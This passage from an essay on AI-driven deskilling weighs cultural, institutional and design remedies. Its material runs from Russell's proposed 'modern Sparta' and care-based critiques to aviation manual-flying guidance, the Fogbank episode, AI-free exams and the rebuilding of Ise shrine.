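Making people give up money or points for answers is less promising. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles worth 15 cents each. Some could buy clues for 1.5 cents each and others for 2.7 cents. The first group bought 6.7 clues on average and the second 3.3, and when the clues stopped, the first group had improved less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Maier's team used points instead, awarding 10 for a correct answer if the participant had asked only for guidance and 1 if they had asked for the solution. Participants sought help on about a quarter fewer problems, but they still requested the complete answer on 63% of the problems where they sought help. Their later test scores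 did not improve. Losing money or points may discourage people from seeking useful hints as well as answers.

Rules could reach people who would never choose a more demanding assistant. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose time limits that users cannot override, and point out that free chatbots already cut people off for financial reasons. They report that China has announced provisional measures that include such limits, while most other countries' AI laws don't address lost skill directly. But a time limit is a better remedy for compulsive use than for deskilling, because a student can copy fifty answers in ten minutes or spend three hours being taught.

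A rule about defaults would be better targeted. It could require assistants sold to schools or used by trainees to give guidance by default, and let the school or employer decide who may change the setting. Employers are in a stronger position than app designers because they choose the software and can see how people use it. But as Lovett describes, a firm may pay for slower work today and then lose the trained worker to a competitor.

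### One user's skill and a society's

Even if everyone used such a design, it would protect only the skills its users chose to practise. Fifty million people could learn algebra from excellent tutors while nobody learned to run the pension system. An assistant also can't keep engineers in practice if a ministry has stopped hiring them.

Helping one person can reduce what others are able to do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that helps its user in a way that leaves a bystander with the same result whatever the bystander does. In the pension system, an agent that let officials change the rules every day would give them many more options. But pensioners' appeals might then never succeed, because the rule they were appealing against would already have changed.

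However, a society needs only some of its people to be skilled, and the objection that people prefer convenience is much weaker for a small group of specialists. Airlines require pilots to take simulator tests whether or not they like them, and a ministry could likewise require its trainees to use an assistant that gives hints.

Protecting the society would also require a different kind of design, concerned more with the systems that AI runs than with how a chatbot behaves. The pension agents would have to keep the software readable by people, make changes small enough to undo, and keep manual controls working. These measures would not teach anyone anything by themselves, so the ministry would still have to pay engineers to practise with the controls.

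## Cultural and institutional remedies

People can switch from an assistant that limits its help to one that doesn't, so Russell proposes changing what people want. *Human Compatible* calls for a cultural movement that would turn people towards "autonomy, agency, and ability" and away from self-indulgence. Russell likens it to a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos, and admits that it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale". He adds that, to avoid making things worse, people might need superintelligent machines to help shape the movement and find the right balance for each person. The proposal takes up about a paragraph and leaves most of the difficulties for others to resolve.

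### A modern Sparta

Every society shapes what its children want, and Russell points out that businesses already shape adults' preferences through advertising, so the idea is less sinister than it sounds. If nobody promotes ability, people will hear mainly from companies that sell convenience. Deliberate campaigns sometimes change what large numbers of people want. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% by the early 2020s. But that took taxes, smoking bans and decades of evidence that cigarettes kill, and there is no similarly visible evidence of harm to show contented AI users.

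Russell could have drawn more from his comparison with Sparta, which shows that people who don't have to work can still keep up a demanding skill. Spartan citizens did little ordinary work because a subject people, the helots, farmed the land for them, and for centuries they stayed skilled at fighting by sending boys away at seven for years of compulsory training. But the training had a practical purpose, since the helots far outnumbered the citizens and sometimes revolted. Sparta is therefore not an example of the culture Russell needs, one that keeps people learning when they no longer have to. It was also hard on those who fell behind. Citizens who couldn't pay for their share of the communal meals lost their status, which is partly why the number of full citizens fell from perhaps 8,000 in 480 BC to roughly 1,000 by 371 BC.

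Nobody has the authority to run such a movement worldwide, though some people have started on a smaller scale. *Offloading Ourselves*, by Boyd, Drexel and Elmore, presents the founding document of a council of nineteen public thinkers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on how AI challenges what it means to be human. The council may start a debate, but it can do little to change how a billion people spend their free time.

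The Catholic Church has much greater reach, with well over 100,000 schools. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the Vatican's summary, Leo wants a critical education that teaches people to tell truth from falsehood, and warns that work may lose its human value when efficiency becomes the dominant criterion. The summary mentions "digital dependence", but as a threat to freedom that comes with massive data collection, which is closer to surveillance than to lost skill. Schools that followed Leo's advice on education might still help people keep some of their ability to check what machines produce.

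Russell's own ethics make the movement hard to justify. His machines exist to satisfy preferences, and if that is all that matters, it seems perverse to give people preferences that take more effort to satisfy. He can answer that most people already want, on reflection, to stay capable, but this doesn't cover descendants who have never had that wish. To justify shaping their preferences, Russell would need a view of what makes a life go well regardless of what the person living it wants. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks preference-based ethics faces serious objections anyway, and takes ethics to be about living a flourishing life and what people owe one another.

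People disagree about what counts as flourishing. In *Why a commitment to pluralism should limit how humanity is reengineered*, Frischmann and Selinger imagine people distributing points among human traits, as players do when they create a game character. One person might put more points into autonomy and another into sociality. A global campaign for autonomy would make that choice for both of them. However, the campaign need not reach everybody, because a society needs only enough competent people to run things.

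Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a different objection, taken from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people develop judgement only by making choices. Someone who merely follows custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". On this view, a culture in which everyone learns engineering because everyone else does would produce engineers who had not learned to think independently. Mill's point is overstated, since most children learn to read because adults make them, and reading later helps them choose for themselves. But it suggests a reasonable test of whether a culture's influence is acceptable: whether it leaves people better able to criticise and reject that influence.

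The test is harder to pass when machines do the shaping. Russell himself criticizes social media algorithms for changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable, and he expects future rules to forbid designs that consistently manipulate preferences. He also warns in *If We Succeed* that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Teaching people to want demanding things would at least make their preferences harder to satisfy, but if a machine influenced each person privately, people couldn't tell how far their new ideals were their own.

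AI can help draft a school curriculum meant to keep people from depending on it, as long as teachers and voters then debate the draft and can amend or reject it. Its help defeats the purpose if people keep learning only while it prompts them, because they would still be relying on AI. One way to test this would be to switch off the prompts for a year and see how many people still attend class.

### Care instead of ability

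Rousse agrees with Russell that the remedy has to be cultural, but thinks Russell "misidentifies what is most at risk". Russell wants to protect knowledge and autonomy, while Rousse is more afraid that people will stop caring about anything. In a note published with a video of the talk, Rousse says "existential" refers to the extinction of meaning, not of the human species. Care in this sense is a set of four skills that people have to practise, not a feeling of affection.

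Receptivity is the capacity to be struck by something before working out whether it is useful. An official at the pensions ministry might read through a box of letters, notice how many widows are confused by the same form, and be unable to stop thinking about it. An AI agent that answered every letter correctly would help each widow, but the official would never see the letters.

Articulation turns a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. Rousse's examples include the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against mistreatment at work, and Russell's "human enfeeblement". If an official asks a chatbot to write a complaint about a form, the complaint may be better written, but the official may never work out exactly what was wrong with the form.

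Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a project or a person without a guarantee. Rousse mentions Martin Luther's "Here I stand". A more ordinary case is a nineteen-year-old who trains as an engineer without knowing whether anyone will need engineers or whether the work will still seem worthwhile at thirty. An adviser that always recommended the safest option would talk the student out of it.

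Coordination involves making requests and promises, and putting things right when those requests and promises break down. If two officials let their AI agents agree a deadline, the date appears in both calendars, but neither official has promised the other anything. If the deadline is missed, neither may feel obliged to apologise or resolve the problem.

People could lose these skills and remain excellent engineers, and a campaign modelled on Sparta would miss that loss. But the criticism of Russell is a little unfair. He worries about lost purpose too, and in his interview with 80,000 Hours he asked what kind of culture would produce adults who keep their curiosity and vigour. Rousse also supports the claim that AI wears these skills away with examples rather than evidence. An official who no longer has to arrange meetings may have more attention left for the widows. Care doesn't guarantee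 competence or good aims either. A country could care passionately about its pension system and still be unable to repair it, and Rousse notes that drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does.

Rousse builds partly on Christian's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), which describes how methods of training AI have changed its implied relationship with people. A designer who writes a rule for scoring a machine's behaviour resembles a manager setting incentives. A machine that works out someone's goals by watching them resembles an apprentice. A machine trained on many people's ratings gives the answer a focus group would like best. Christian thinks this progression is moving towards care, but that true care requires more than adopting another person's goals, because it also helps people look after one another and eventually stop needing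 care.

Forster's Machine fails by this standard, and so does the automated house that cooks for a family and ties the children's shoes in Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950). The father takes away the machine that paints pictures so that his son will learn to paint, but the boy says he only wants to look, listen and smell. Christian uses the scene to argue against optimists who expect people with fewer chores to take up the arts.

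Christian accepts that the standard does not fit every case, since hospice care can't aim at independence. A good carer also sometimes refuses requests, and a machine that only served a compulsive gambler's apparent wishes would be an enabler. Christian lists several possible grounds for refusal, such as what the person's future self would be grateful for, but doesn't choose among them.

Both accounts are mostly about design. Rousse ends with questions to ask about an AI system, such as whether it supports or replaces its users' own efforts to put things into words, and Christian describes how a good mechanical carer would behave. Users could still leave such systems for ones that cater to them. The demand that people keep looking after one another is more cultural, since a designer can leave room for that care but can't make people provide it.

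AI companies may also adopt the language of care more easily than the practice. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney raise this concern in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, citing Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's June 2026 recommendation that displaced workers move into caring jobs. A company that charges a monthly fee has an obvious reason not to help its customers stop needing it.

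### Practice, reserves and examinations

Remedies can be institutional as well as cultural or technical, since institutions can require or pay people to stay capable regardless of their preferences. Aviation is the usual model. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises that every airline pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand, and that the pilot who isn't flying should always be ready to intervene. It also advises airlines to identify suitable occasions for pilots to practise on ordinary flights. The FAA warns that policies concerned only with how to use automation can shift responsibility from the pilots to the machine.

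None of this advice is binding, although the law requires airlines to train pilots in the subjects it covers. In Europe, EASA (2013) issued and later revised a bulletin aimed at balancing automation and manual skill, but its recommendations are also not mandatory. In May 2026 AOPA, an American pilots' association, was still urging corporate crews and people who fly their own aircraft to follow the FAA's advice.

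The FAA's guidance also took 26 years to arrive, a long time for an industry that investigates its accidents so thoroughly. In 1996, an FAA team reported problems with how crews managed automation. A follow-up report came out in 2013, an advisory committee began issuing recommendations in 2015, and the FAA published its guidance in November 2022. Training and equipment improved in the meantime.

The evidence that pilots need practice is stronger than the evidence that the advice works. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, describes an airline-industry survey with 5,650 respondents. The overall results were that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice and should be able to revert to hand flying. A working group's recommendations, published by the FAA, cite a NASA study in which cognitive skills such as navigation and recognising failures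 eroded quickly without practice. Supervisors of AI in other professions need these cognitive skills most, so a rehearsal at the pensions ministry should make engineers diagnose a fault as well as follow a checklist for making payments by hand.

Practice is cheap in aviation because the pilots are on board anyway. Suppose a pensions ministry required every bidder for a contract to employ twelve engineers at £100,000 each and have them run the system by hand for one month a year. For a company that relies on AI agents and bids £8 million, the month of practice would cost £100,000, or just over 1% of the bid, but employing the engineers all year would cost £1.2 million, or 15%. A rule requiring practice is therefore of little use without a rule requiring staff. Airlines would save money if they could weaken their staffing rules. In 2025 Europe's aviation regulator concluded that, with current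 cockpits, researchers had not shown that one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as two.

Governments also pay for reserves of expertise they hope not to use. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it spends billions of dollars a year maintaining its weapons and the expertise of its weapons laboratories. Even so, when it set out to refurbish an old warhead, it had largely lost the knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The plant had kept few records, and most of the staff who knew the process had left. Relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars, and engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity the workers hadn't known about.

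Fogbank is good evidence that written records are a poor substitute for people, as Russell claims, and that people can recover lost knowledge if somebody pays for the work. It also suggests that experts kept in reserve have to keep doing the work, not just stay on the payroll. Paying them for each hour of practice would invite abuse. Christian recounts how the economist Joshua Gans offered his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding him water.

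Exams without AI are cheaper and already common. The accountancy body ACCA, which has more than half a million students worldwide, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because AI had made cheating too hard to control. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into supervised ones and open ones that allow AI. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several AI companies switched off the feature that lets students photograph a question and get an answer.

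These measures cost money for rooms and invigilators, and they are harder on candidates who live far away or have disabilities. They also favour skills that a student can demonstrate in three hours. But they give students a practical reason to learn, which Russell expects to disappear. That reason lasts only while somebody values the result. If accountancy firms let AI do the accounts and stop caring who passed, candidates will stop caring too. An accountant who passed at twenty-four may also have forgotten the material by forty-five, because most professions, unlike aviation, don't examine people again.

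### Limits on delegation, and bans

The law already reserves some decisions for people. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that machines make alone. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether an insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work.

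Such rules protect jobs and make somebody answerable, but they take up professionals' time and preserve skill only if the professional really makes the decision. ProPublica reported that in 2022 doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that software had flagged for rejection. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could strengthen that requirement by sending overseers some cases with known errors and suspending those who kept approving them.

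A complete ban, like the one in *Erewhon*, would preserve more skill than any of these measures, but it would also deprive people of better medicine and everything else AI can do. Perhaps the closest real example is the Old Order Amish, about 400,000 people in North America whose communities each decide which technologies to accept, largely by considering the effects on the community. They have preserved horse farming and a good deal of carpentry. Most of their children choose to join the church as adults, so this demanding culture has lasted without force. But the Amish rely on outside hospitals and engineers, and a whole country that lived as they do would have no outsiders to rely on.

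The Amish can keep their rules partly because they don't try to outcompete their neighbors. Most firms do try to outcompete their rivals, so they need a rule that binds those rivals too, such as a licensing requirement. Licensing should work well for the pension system, where the ministry is the only customer and can refuse to deal with a company that has no engineers. It would work less well for a firm selling software abroad against competitors who don't need a license, and worst for armies. A rule also has to be enforceable. China's AI companies were able to switch off one feature for a few days in June, but nobody can supervise what students do at home for the rest of the year.

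### Chess, sport and crafts

The most encouraging evidence for a cultural remedy is that people keep up many skills at which machines beat them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, 28 years after a computer beat the world champion. People still train for marathons, although cars are faster than any runner. So being outperformed by machines is not enough to make people give up a skill.

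These activities survive, however, under rules that limit help from machines. Chess tournaments ban computer assistance, and cycling officials X-ray bicycles for hidden motors. Correspondence chess, which allows computers, gives some idea of what happens without such rules. At the highest level, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Even with protection, some people lose heart. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

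Games are also enjoyable to learn, and players can see themselves improve, whereas maintaining old pension software offers little of either. Even a popular hobby may not preserve the capacity that the skill once supported. Many people still ride horses, but no large city has enough horses, riders and blacksmiths to manage without motor vehicles.

Crafts are a closer comparison because they make useful things. They often survive on a few enthusiasts, which is precarious but sometimes enough. The British charity Heritage Crafts listed hand sieve-making as extinct in 2017, but new makers have since revived it. However, one person can learn sieve-making in a workshop, while a power grid needs thousands of people with different skills who can work together.

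The Shinto shrine at Ise in Japan has a more dependable way to preserve skills. Its carpenters rebuild the main buildings every twenty years, whether or not they need replacing, so that young carpenters can learn from people who have done it before. The tradition is about 1,300 years old, and the rebuilding completed in 2013 cost more than 50 billion yen. Civil wars once interrupted it for over a century, but it resumed, presumably with the help of carpenters who had kept working on other buildings. Ise combines cultural and institutional remedies, since people pay for the work because they revere the shrine, and the schedule gives carpenters a reason to learn. Pension software doesn't inspire that reverence, but a ministry could still have its engineers rebuild one part of it by hand every few years.
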